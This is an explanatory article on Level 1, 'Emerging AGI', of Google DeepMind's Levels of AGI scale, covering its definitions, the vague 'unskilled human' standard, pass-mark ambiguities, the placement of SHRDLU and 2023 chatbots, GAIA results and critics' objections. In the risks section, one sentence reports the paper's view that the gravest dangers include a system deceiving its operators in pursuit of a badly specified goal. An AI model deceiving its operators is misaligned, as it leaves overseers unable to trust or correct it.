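# "Emerging AGI": Level 1 of Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

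## How the paper of November 2023 defined Level 1

"Emerging AGI" is the lowest of five grades for general-purpose AI on a scale that eight Google DeepMind researchers published in November 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks. People have long disagreed about how well it must do them. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Level 1, Emerging, is for systems "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human". The paper placed ChatGPT and its rivals of the day at this level.

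Mark Gubrud first used the term "AGI" in 1997, in a paper on military technology, for systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, later one of the paper's eight authors at Google DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Many definitions followed. OpenAI's charter described systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, listed five tasks, including writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman preferred the term "artificial capable intelligence" and proposed testing whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine such definitions and remarked that 100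 AI experts asked to define AGI would probably give 100 different definitions.

In the newest of the nine, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (October 2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the large language models of that year (neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce text) already were AGI. They based this on the models' breadth. Older programs did only the job they were built for, such as playing chess (Deep Blue) or diagnosing bacterial infections (MYCIN). The new models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, switch between summarising and translating, handle images as well as text, converse in dozens of languages, and pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought this last ability especially significant, because it extends a model's range beyond the tasks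 in its training data to any task a user can describe.

They acknowledged that the models invented scholarly citations and court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. But ENIAC, the machine of 1945, still counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though today's computers are far faster and more reliable.

Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but replied that it "must also be paired with a measure of performance". A model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is general but does not perform well enough. The two groups hardly disagree about the facts. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also wrote that the models perform "competently" at nearly any information task that people can put into words and score, so they had some standard in mind but never specified it. The scale was an attempt to define one, and it places Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's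 kind of AGI at Level 1.

### Two axes and six levels

Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen level of performance. The second definition depends on the first, because you have to decide how well a system must do a task before you can count the tasks it covers.

The framework has six levels of performance and two columns for generality. The narrow column is for systems that do one clearly limited task or set of tasks. The general column is for systems that do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill.

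| Level | Performance required | Name in the general column |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | General Non-AI |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Emerging AGI |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Competent AGI |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Expert AGI |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Exceptional AGI |
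| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | Artificial Superintelligence |

The narrow column follows the same pattern, with Emerging Narrow AI, Competent Narrow AI and so on. The 2023 text called Level 4 "Virtuoso". *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the same paper, changed the word to "Exceptional" in a later revision.

A grade is the minimum level a system reaches on most tasks. The system may do much better on some of them, so ChatGPT could write short essays at the Competent level and still rate as Emerging overall.

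The 2023 scheme grades generality more crudely than performance. It has six levels of performance but only two columns for generality, so a system is either in the general column or out of it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that generality comes in degrees, and replaces the two columns with six steps that run from no task at all, through a single speciality such as one game, to the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. It places ChatGPT-3.5 on the fourth step, which is for systems that work across several different domains. The fifth is for systems that manage the majority of human cognitive domains.

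Morris and colleagues also set out six principles for any definition of AGI, four of which determine what can count towards Level 1. One is to consider capabilities and ignore processes, so a system need not be conscious, or think or understand as people do. A chatbot's level therefore depends on things like whether it gets sums right, not on whether it merely predicts the next word.

The tasks are also non-physical. A robot body would add to a system's generality, but the authors do not require one, so Marcus's kitchen task is excluded. They do regard metacognitive tasks as prerequisites for generality. These include learning new skills, knowing when to ask a person for help and, in the 2024 version, modelling what others think and want.

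"Levels of AGI" rates a system by what it can do, whether or not it is deployed. A system that does the tasks in a test has the level even if its makers never release it. Otherwise, a law or safety concern that kept a system off the market would also lower its rating, even though its abilities had not changed. The paper acknowledges that test results can overstate how well a system performs in practice. It rates DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work.

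The remaining principle is to define levels along the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint. The levels are modelled on those that engineers and regulators use for driving automation, which run from no automation to a car that needs no driver. Rival definitions of AGI can each fit at a different level. Legg's old definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, matches Competent AGI, while OpenAI's threshold of replacing human labour matches Level 4. The scale also means that even Level 1 has "AGI" in its name, which critics consider a misuse of the term.

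### The unskilled human

Level 1 has only the phrase "an unskilled human" as its reference point, with no percentile, sample or test. Levels 2, 3 and 4 each use a percentile of adults who already have the relevant skill. To rate a system's written English, for example, testers would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. Level 5 needs no percentile because the system has to outperform everyone.

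"Unskilled human" most naturally means a person who lacks the skill that the task needs, given the contrast with skilled adults. In translation from Finnish, for example, fewer than one person in a thousand knows the language, and almost anyone else would score close to zero. A system that recognises a handful of Finnish words would therefore qualify for Level 1. So would a system that falls just short of the median Finnish translator, because "somewhat better" sets no clear upper limit and Level 1 in effect ends where Level 2 begins.

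Nearly every adult can retell a short story or work out why a friend is annoyed. For tasks like these, the skilled adults are nearly all adults, so the bar for Level 2 is the median person. Unskilled humans are hard to find. If "unskilled human" means an ordinary person without special training, the bar for Level 1 is close to ordinary human ability and nearly the same as the bar for Level 2. If it means the people who are worst at the task, the bar is lower, but someone has to decide how bad they may be.

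*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, with people on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require no specialist knowledge. People averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, about one standard deviation lower, which puts it ahead of roughly one person in six if human scores follow a normal curve. Whether that is "equal to an unskilled human" depends on which unskilled human it is compared with. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75% and so passed on either reading. On the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15, against an average of 6.24 for the human comparison group. Most adults would score close to zero on that contest, so the choice of unskilled human doesn't affect the result.

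Level 1 is hardest to meet on tasks that people find easy. A system needs very little ability to meet the standard in law, medicine and Finnish, but it can still fall short on something a teenager does without thinking.

The same 2026 paper discusses which people to measure AI against. Its two main candidates are a representative sample of adults, judged by their typical performance, and a sample of experts. It recommends groups because no single person is equally good at everything. Level 1 instead uses a single unskilled human as its standard.

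In 2023 Morris and colleagues left open whether the humans in a comparison may use tools. If a person who knows no Finnish may use a translation app, the standard an AI must meet rises from almost no Finnish to quite good Finnish.

Part of this trouble affects any comparison with "humans". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the class is ill-defined, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, add that AI researchers often measure against whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online crowd workers. Their remedy is to rate each test question by the share of the whole world's population that would answer it correctly, on a logarithmic scale. With a base of 10, the difficulty of a question is

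L = −log₁₀(p),

where p is that share. If nearly everyone can do a task, L is close to 0. If one person in a thousand can, L is 3, and translating Finnish would come out a little above that. A scale like this would at least tell a tester what to expect of a person picked at random. The catch is that nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues have a language model estimate p from smaller human samples.

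Percentiles of skilled adults also have some of these problems, since someone still has to find and test those adults. But this standard specifies whom to look for. In their 2026 protocol, Burnell and colleagues chose a group that a tester could recruit, a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school.

### Which tasks, and how many of them

Even with a precise definition of the unskilled human, Level 1 would be incomplete, because Emerging AGI requires a system to perform at that level on most of a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues say they have not settled which tasks make up the range, what proportion of them a system must master, or whether some are compulsory. They propose no benchmark because, they argue, building one is immensely complex and needs people from many organisations and disciplines.

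The DeepMind authors wanted a test that would cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and the learning of new skills. Testers would keep adding to it, since nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores rival accounts of AGI against a common set of criteria, gives the scheme partial marks for testability because the test "exists in principle with execution unspecified". It also notes that nobody apart from the DeepMind authors has the job of certifying that a system has reached a level. This assessment seems fair, although the DeepMind authors never presented the scheme as a finished test.

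"Levels of AGI" includes metacognitive tasks in the heading of its general column and treats them as prerequisites for generality, but its discussion of testing leaves open whether a system must always pass them. The answer matters for chatbots. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count a model as having learned something if it picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Burnell and colleagues set a higher standard for robust behaviour, which requires a system to retain new skills over time.

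The pass mark is no clearer. Morris and colleagues define a grade by performance over "most" tasks, and they write that testers can credit a system with a level of generality once it passes "the majority" of the future benchmark at that level. Taken literally, this is anything over half. Yet in a footnote they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100, and they give 90% as an example of a rule they hesitate to set. The sentence with that footnote adds that, to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, one need only find several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. A system that passes 60 tasks out of 100 would therefore meet the majority rule but fail this second test if people can typically do the other 40.

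Suppose testers try a system on ten tasks, and it reaches the unskilled level on all ten and the median of skilled adults on seven. Under a majority rule, seven is enough for Level 2, so the system is rated Competent AGI. Under a 90% rule, it would need nine, so it stays at Level 1 as Emerging AGI. The authors think Level 2 best matches many earlier ideas of AGI, and reaching it may bring rapid social change.

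The choice of tasks can change the result just as much. Suppose one of the seven strong tasks is translation, and the testers count 21 languages separately. If the system reaches the skilled median in all of them, it now passes 27 tasks out of 30, or exactly 90%, and becomes Competent AGI under the strict rule without improving at anything. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the number of languages a system knows as stored knowledge, separate from the ability to learn a language. Alternatively, if learning a new skill is one of the three weak tasks and is compulsory, the system is Emerging AGI under both rules and with either list.

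The pass mark also determines which systems qualify for Level 1. A weaker system that reaches the unskilled level on only seven of the original ten tasks is Emerging AGI if the pass mark is a majority of tasks, but it doesn't count as general if the pass mark is 90%.

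## Which systems were placed at Level 1, from SHRDLU to Gemini

Morris and colleagues had no benchmark or pass mark, so they placed systems on their scale by judgement and call the placements approximate. They relied on published descriptions and experience of using the systems, and they report no tests of their own. At Level 1, they put old rule-based programs in the narrow column and the chatbots of 2023 in the general column.

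### SHRDLU and Emerging Narrow AI

"Good old-fashioned AI" is a nickname for programs whose makers hand-code knowledge as symbols and explicit rules instead of training them on data. The paper's example is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for a doctorate at MIT in 1970. A person typed English at a terminal, and SHRDLU typed replies and used a simulated hand to move toy blocks around a simulated table.

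Winograd thought a computer could not handle language without some knowledge of the subject. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) gives the example of city councilmen who refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". Here "they" means the councilmen, but if the sentence ends "because they advocated revolution", it means the women. A translator into French has to know which, since French has separate masculine and feminine words for "they". This takes knowledge of how councilmen usually behave, because grammar does not settle it. Winograd gave his program this kind of knowledge about one small subject, a table of blocks.

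SHRDLU could handle quite complicated English about its blocks. Winograd could tell it to find a block bigger than the one it was holding and put it in the box. He could also ask whether it had touched any pyramid before it moved the green one, and follow up with "When did you pick it up?" and "Why?". *SHRDLU the Robot* reproduces a dialogue in which the program is told to pick up a big red block with a green cube on top, so the arm has to move the cube first. The program used earlier sentences to work out what words like "it" referred to, and typed a question back when it could not. It also accepted new facts, such as which blocks belonged to Winograd.

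SHRDLU's limits show up in the same kind of conversation. In the annotated transcript *Winograd's SHRDLU*, the program is asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid and answers "I don't know", because it has found no example of one doing so. When told to stack two pyramids, it tries and then replies "I can't", though a child could see the problem from their shape. SHRDLU had no knowledge of anything outside its world of blocks, and it could not have interpreted Winograd's sentence about the councilmen. The IT History Society's *Terry Allen Winograd* describes it as a classic example of how hard it is to build up a computer's knowledge by hand, and of how "brittle" the resulting programs are.

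SHRDLU is clearly narrow. Winograd adapted its language programs to other uses, but someone had to write in the knowledge for each new subject. Its performance is harder to grade. Moving blocks on command takes no training, so SHRDLU would have to match an ordinary adult to reach Level 2. It could follow long commands and keep a record of what it had done, but it got stuck on a question about pyramids that an ordinary adult would answer at once. Level 1 seems about right, though nobody seems to have measured SHRDLU against people.

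### Is the ordering consistent?

The narrow column contains a varied set of systems:

| Level | Examples in the narrow column |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | rule-based programs such as SHRDLU |
| 2, Competent | Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; the best language models at short essays and simple coding |
| 3, Expert | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 |
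| 4, Exceptional | Deep Blue (chess); AlphaGo (Go) |
| 5, Superhuman | AlphaFold (protein structure); AlphaZero and Stockfish (board games) |

The top of the column is the most convincing part because game results and laboratory measurements make it fairly easy to compare these systems with people. Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but lost one game of the match, so Level 4 suits it better than Level 5. Stockfish, a modern chess program that no human can match, is at Level 5. "Levels of AGI" also places AlphaFold at Level 5, because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists can.

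Siri's placement is harder to justify. *Levels of AGI* does not identify the skilled adults it compares Siri with. If they are human personal assistants, Siri hardly reached the median in 2023. It handled many more kinds of request than SHRDLU, but that breadth is supposed to count towards generality, not performance.

The reason for DALL-E 2's rating doesn't fit the scale either. "Levels of AGI" estimates that DALL-E 2 is Expert (Level 3) because its pictures are better than "most people are able to draw". But Level 3 compares a system with skilled adults, and most people cannot draw well, so beating them would show only that DALL-E 2 had reached Level 1. It may still deserve Level 3, but someone would have to compare it with illustrators to find out.

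A calculator does arithmetic better than any person, so on performance alone it would be at Level 5. "Levels of AGI" puts it at Level 0 because it doesn't count calculators as AI. But SHRDLU, which is at Level 1, also follows rules that people wrote. The scheme's first principle is to judge capabilities and not processes, so it needs some other reason to count SHRDLU as AI and a calculator as ordinary software. Level 0 separates AI from other software by convention, while the levels above it measure performance.

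These inconsistencies matter little for Deep Blue or AlphaFold. They matter more near the bottom of the scale, where the chatbots are.

### The chatbots of 2023

Morris and colleagues judged that, as of September 2023, the leading chatbots were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore classed the chatbots as Emerging AGI until the models became Competent at a broader set of tasks. So the same models appear in the table twice, as Competent Narrow AI for essays and code and as Emerging AGI overall.

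This explains why the chatbots were not at Level 2, but it is weaker evidence that they had reached Level 1, because "Levels of AGI" describes their mathematics as Emerging without comparing it to an unskilled person's.

One such comparison, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), came out in the same month as the paper. It contains 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps. One asks how many patients enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. Another supplies a fast-food chain's sales spreadsheet and asks for total food sales, excluding drinks. Each question has one short correct answer, so a computer can mark the responses.

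The researchers tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on its own, with plugins (add-on tools for jobs such as web browsing and calculation), and inside AutoGPT, a program that lets the model choose and use tools by itself. The overall figures below for GPT-4 alone and AutoGPT are averages weighted by the number of questions.

| | Easiest (146 questions) | Middle (245) | Hardest (75) | Overall |
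|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 92% | 87% | 92% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30% | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14% | 0.4% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4 alone | 9% | 3% | 0% | 4% |

The people were paid annotators in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree, so they were not a random sample. They had web browsers and other tools, and averaged about 7 minutes on the easiest questions and 18 on the hardest. The researchers repaired or dropped questions on which the annotators disagreed, which probably raised the human score, but they also helped GPT-4 by picking the plugins they thought best for each question. People without degrees might well score below 92%, but it is hard to believe they would score near 15%.

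GPT-4 did far better than untrained people on a different test, MMLU, which has about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and the sciences. Mialon and colleagues cite scores of 86.4% for GPT-4, 34.5% for people without specialist training, and an estimated 89.8% for experts. So in late 2023 GPT-4 was close to expert level on academic questions but far below ordinary people at looking something up and doing a calculation with it.

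Whether GPT-4 was "equal to an unskilled human" overall depends on how many tasks a system must pass, which Morris and colleagues did not specify. If it must reach the unskilled level on just over half of all tasks, GPT-4 probably qualified, since GAIA covers only one family of tasks and the model wrote, translated and answered exam questions better than most untrained people. But GAIA also contains hundreds of tasks that people can typically do and GPT-4 could not. Under the paper's stricter test, a few such tasks are enough to rule a system out, so ChatGPT had not yet reached Level 1.

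Mialon and colleagues did not draw this conclusion. They accepted that ChatGPT was one level below Competent, and suggested that a system able to solve GAIA would arguably be a "competent General AI". That may overstate what solving GAIA would show, because its questions are all in English and, as they acknowledge, it doesn't test actions such as booking a meeting.

Scores on GAIA have since risen well above 15%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 language models on GAIA's 165 public questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored highest, at 64.8%. By June 2026, the top entry on the official GAIA leaderboard had reached 93.4% on the questions whose answers are secret. That system combined several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. It scored 98% on the easiest questions, 92% on the middle group and 88% on the hardest, matching or slightly exceeding the 2023 annotators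 in each group. GAIA's maintainers have closed the leaderboard for the public questions as "no longer informative".

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) still charts the 2023 GAIA result among the areas where people keep an advantage, though it adds that AI agents have improved since. People no longer have that advantage on GAIA.

### From the first version to the fifth

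The first version of the paper, dated 4 November 2023, listed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 as Emerging AGI. The Decoder's article at the time, *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind*, interpreted the placement as covering models as capable as GPT-4. A later revision of the paper added Gemini, which Google launched in December 2023.

In 2024 Morris and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. It was a position paper, a category for arguments about the field, and ICML's rules for that category required a small change to the title.

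The paper's fifth version, from September 2025, renamed Level 4 but left the Level 1 entries unchanged, even though Google had dropped the name Bard in February 2024 and called that chatbot Gemini too. The reasoning about chatbots is still dated September 2023, three months before Gemini existed, so the paper offers no separate argument for Gemini's place. The 2025 version is also not a new finding that the chatbots of that year were still at Level 1.

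### What Level 1 allows, and its risks

Morris and colleagues also grade autonomy, or how much of a task people hand over to an AI system. Their six levels run from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. For each level, they estimate how capable a system must be before people can use it that way successfully.

Emerging Narrow AI makes it possible to use a system as a tool, with a person controlling the whole task and the system doing routine parts of it. Emerging AGI makes it likely that a system will be used as a consultant, which does a substantial piece of work, such as summarising a set of documents or generating code, but only when a person asks. Emerging AGI also makes it possible, though not yet likely, to use a system as a collaborator, with person and machine setting goals and dividing up the work as equals. "Levels of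 AGI" lists that use as likely with Competent AGI.

"Levels of AGI" treats a general system as a likely consultant from Level 1, but a narrow one only from Level 3. It attributes the difference to the uneven abilities of general systems. A chatbot at Level 1 overall may reach Level 2 or even 3 on some tasks, and people can consult it about those. They need to know which tasks those are, though, and a chatbot's fluent answers don't make that obvious.

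"Levels of AGI" lists over-trust, radicalisation and targeted manipulation as risks of using AI as a consultant. For AI used as a collaborator, it lists rapid social change and the tendency to treat a machine as a person, including one-sided emotional attachments. The paper associates Emerging and Competent AGI with mistakes in carrying out tasks, which Expert AGI would probably reduce. Below the Expert level, according to the paper, most risks are likely to come from what people do with the systems, whether by accident or with intent to harm. It associates mass job losses with Expert AGI, and describes the gravest dangers, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, as most likely to emerge at Levels 4 and 5.

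The GAIA results fit this description of a consultant. GPT-4 scored 15% when a person chose its plugins and about 5% when AutoGPT left the choice to the model. Mialon and colleagues concluded that a person working with GPT-4 and plugins gave the best score for the time spent. "Levels of AGI" suggests that autonomous agents become likely to succeed at Level 4, but developers had already built AutoGPT on an Emerging model in 2023.

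## Objections to calling chatbots AGI, and the replies

The first press reports on the paper disagreed about whether it had called ChatGPT an AGI. The Decoder called ChatGPT "an emerging AGI" in its headline. BusinessWorld's *What we need to talk about when we talk about AI* (2023), a reprinted Bloomberg column, put ChatGPT at Level 1 "just about", but later gave it, without that qualifier, as an example of an AGI with little autonomy. *AGI Defined*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, counted every system in the general column as AGI and none in the narrow column. CXOToday's *DeepMind Defines Artificial General Intelligence* reported instead that the definition excludes the chatbots, because AGI needs both depth and breadth and existing models lack them. That article drew on an interview that Shane Legg and Meredith Ringel Morris had given to MIT Technology Review.

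The confusion persisted in 2026, when *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reported that DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* rated current systems as Competent Narrow AI "rather than any level of genuine AGI". This omits that the table in *Levels of AGI* also lists chatbots as Emerging AGI.

According to CXOToday, Legg recalled in the interview that when "AGI" first came up as a possible book title, nobody saw a need to define it closely, because it was the name of a field of study rather than something someone might build. People only later began asking whether a particular program was an AGI.

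### Is Level 1 already AGI?

Critics of the label can find some of their best support in Morris and colleagues' own paper. They note in their table that Competent AGI, which no public system had reached, best matches many earlier ideas of AGI, and Level 1 falls short of that standard. However, their introduction describes AGI as a system "at least as capable as a human at most tasks", and a Level 1 system could just about meet that description if the human is unskilled.

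Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), reads DeepMind's paper as defining AGI as performance at the 50th percentile of skilled adults. Todd leaves out unskilled adults because employers don't hire people at random for most jobs, so outperforming a randomly chosen person doesn't show very much.

The reply is that the levels mark a path, and that "emerging" tells the reader the system is not there yet. The abstract of the paper supports this, since it speaks of classifying "AGI models and their precursors". Morris and colleagues compare their scale to the one for driving automation, which the engineering body SAE International introduced in 2014:

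| Level | Name | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | a person |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | a person, with help from a single automated system |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | the car does several things at once, but the person must stay engaged |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | the car, in certain conditions, with a person ready to take over |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | the car alone, in certain conditions |
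| 5 | Full Driving Automation | the car alone, in all conditions |

The comparison with self-driving cars is a good argument for having levels. A car can have some automation without being driverless, and lawmakers have found the intermediate levels useful. According to BusinessWorld's column, a Level 2 car may use public roads if a person sits ready to take over, while Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco needed special permission.

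The analogy with SAE's driving levels is a poor argument for the name, though. SAE calls its first level "Driver Assistance", not "emerging driverless car", so it is clear that a person is driving. The same column praises the SAE scale for countering marketing hype, because Tesla's "Autopilot" is only Level 2. Level 1 of the DeepMind scale has the opposite effect, because a company whose chatbot matches an unskilled person can truthfully advertise it as an emerging AGI.

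The two scales also measure different things. SAE's levels describe how a person and a car divide up the work, and a car at a higher level does not necessarily drive better. They are closer to DeepMind's separate scale of autonomy, which runs from tool to agent. "Levels of AGI" notes that a fully self-driving car would probably be Level 4 or 5 *Narrow* AI on its performance scale. A regulator can also check fairly easily whether a car needs someone at the wheel, whereas checking whether a system is "equal to an unskilled human at most tasks" required a benchmark that did not exist.

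Some researchers doubt that chatbots are a step toward AGI. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep neural networks, as saying, "On the road to AGI, Large Language Models are an off-ramp." If LeCun is right, AGI is not emerging from these models, however well they do on tests. One reply is to compare DeepMind's levels with the scale for driving automation, where cruise control has a place whether or not driverless cars grew out of it. Likewise, a chatbot can have Level 1 abilities even if the first Level 2 system works on quite different principles. This reply supports rating chatbots at Level 1, but it doesn't justify the word "emerging", which suggests that more will follow from the same source.

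DeepMind could have given Level 1 a clearer name. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), which was inspired by the DeepMind paper, puts GPT-4 at the first of three levels and calls it "Embryonic AGI", a name few people would take to mean finished AGI. "AGI precursor", a term from DeepMind's own vocabulary, would have been clearer still.

### Is breadth enough?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas has the opposite complaint. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI because of their breadth, and he has not changed his mind. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026). He argues that a language model trains on one narrow task, predicting the next word, but has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world to do it well. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters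 it gains a much broader capacity.

Language and reasoning seem to be separable in the human brain. Musser points out that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that the two are less cleanly separated in language models, and that users can ask the models an open-ended range of things. On this view, how well a system performs is separate from how general it is, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general though barely articulate.

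"Levels of AGI" replies that breadth needs a minimum of performance, and that reply still holds. A user can put any request to a barely articulate model, but also to a program that answers everything with a random sentence. Any threshold Agüera y Arcas uses to exclude that program must be very low. If the earliest language models count, his kind of AGI begins somewhere below Level 1.

A better argument against the qualifier is that people are unreliable too. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the case for the systems of 2026 in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in Nature. They conclude that fair comparisons free of "anthropocentric biases" show that generally intelligent machines exist "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without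 Thought*, describes their method as holding machines to the same standard as people, which has never required perfection. Salvaggio is not persuaded, and regards the result as AGI only "if we squint".

Morris and colleagues accept part of this. They would still call a system general if it failed a few tasks, because people are generally intelligent even though each person performs inconsistently across tasks. But the qualifier "emerging" was fair for the chatbots of 2023, because GPT-4 failed many tasks that year and trailed people on GAIA by much more than the ordinary unevenness of human ability would explain.

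Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, their reply to the Nature commentary, that good scores on many benchmarks don't amount to general intelligence. Developers increasingly train models on the tests themselves, or on synthetic data that closely resembles them, and the models then do worse in settings that differ only modestly. In one medical example, models kept giving accurate answers after researchers removed key inputs, which suggests that they hadn't been relying on those inputs. The models also became unstable when the data shifted slightly.

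This is a serious problem for anyone who assigns levels from test scores. "Levels of AGI" partly anticipated it with one of its six principles, "ecological validity", which means testing systems on tasks that people value in real life, even when these are harder to mark than multiple-choice questions. But the paper did not include such a test, so the principle did not protect its own ratings from the problem.

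### Skill and the ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had, rather than by skill itself. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by writing in more knowledge or supplying more training data. A chess program may beat every grandmaster and still be unable to learn draughts. By Chollet's definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same score, one that needed ten examples is more intelligent than one that needed ten million.

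Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, makes a similar complaint in Musser's article. Current models needed most of the internet for training, but Bach says a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better.

"Levels of AGI" cites Chollet and agrees that a general system must be able to learn new skills, because no developer can prepare a system for every use. Much of Chollet's demand fits the scheme, which requires tests to measure capabilities. Testers could give a system an unfamiliar game, count how many rounds it needs before it plays competently, and compare that with people. Bach's complaint fits less well, since it partly concerns how much a model read before testing, and the scheme doesn't consider how a system acquired its abilities.

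The strongest objection to classing the chatbots of 2023 as general rests on a condition set by the DeepMind paper itself. "Levels of AGI" lists learning new skills in the heading of its general column, but it offers no evidence that the chatbots could do this, and its wording suggests some doubt. It puts "learn" in quotation marks when summarising Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that the models learn from examples in a prompt. It also says that "acquiring the capability to learn new skills" may speed up progress to the next level, which sounds like something still to come. If learning from a prompt counts, the chatbots had at least some of this ability. Otherwise, they lacked a prerequisite of generality and did not belong in the general column.

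Ordinary exams cannot settle whether chatbots are AGI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that tests such as the SAT and the bar exam fail to distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. A person who passes the bar exam can probably do many other things that lawyers do, but the same score is much weaker evidence that a machine can do them.

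Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and argue that behaviour alone, on any test, is weak evidence. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs that contained people from those that didn't, and then sorted pictures they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason abstractly. They also cite a study that compared how people and language models judge news sources. The people and the models often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

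Morris's answer, given to Scientific American, is that how language models produce their output is among the "important scientific questions", but the paper set out to "acknowledge the practicality of what's happening". The news example is also less of a challenge to the scheme than it first appears, because a tester can observe overconfidence. "Levels of AGI" lists calibration, or how well a system predicts whether it will get something right, among the metacognitive skills to test. A benchmark that scored confidence as well as verdicts would find the difference between the people and the models, which verdicts alone would not show.

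### How general is a chatbot?

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who replaced the two columns with six grades in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the DeepMind taxonomy a valuable starting point but say that people who want to forecast a system's impact need to know *how* general it is. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind too, so this is partly a disagreement among colleagues. Their full scale, with the systems they place on it, is:

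| Grade | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | no task in any domain | |
| G.1 | one specific task, such as a single game | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | a closely related set of tasks | Waymo's driverless car |
| G.3 | tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | |
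| G.5 | the entire suite of human cognitive tasks | |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call ChatGPT-3.5's generality grade relatively high. However, Emerging AGI is supposed to cover *most* of a wide range of tasks, which sounds more like their G.4. Taken at face value, the two schemes disagree, and by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grade ChatGPT-3.5 was not general enough to count as Emerging AGI.

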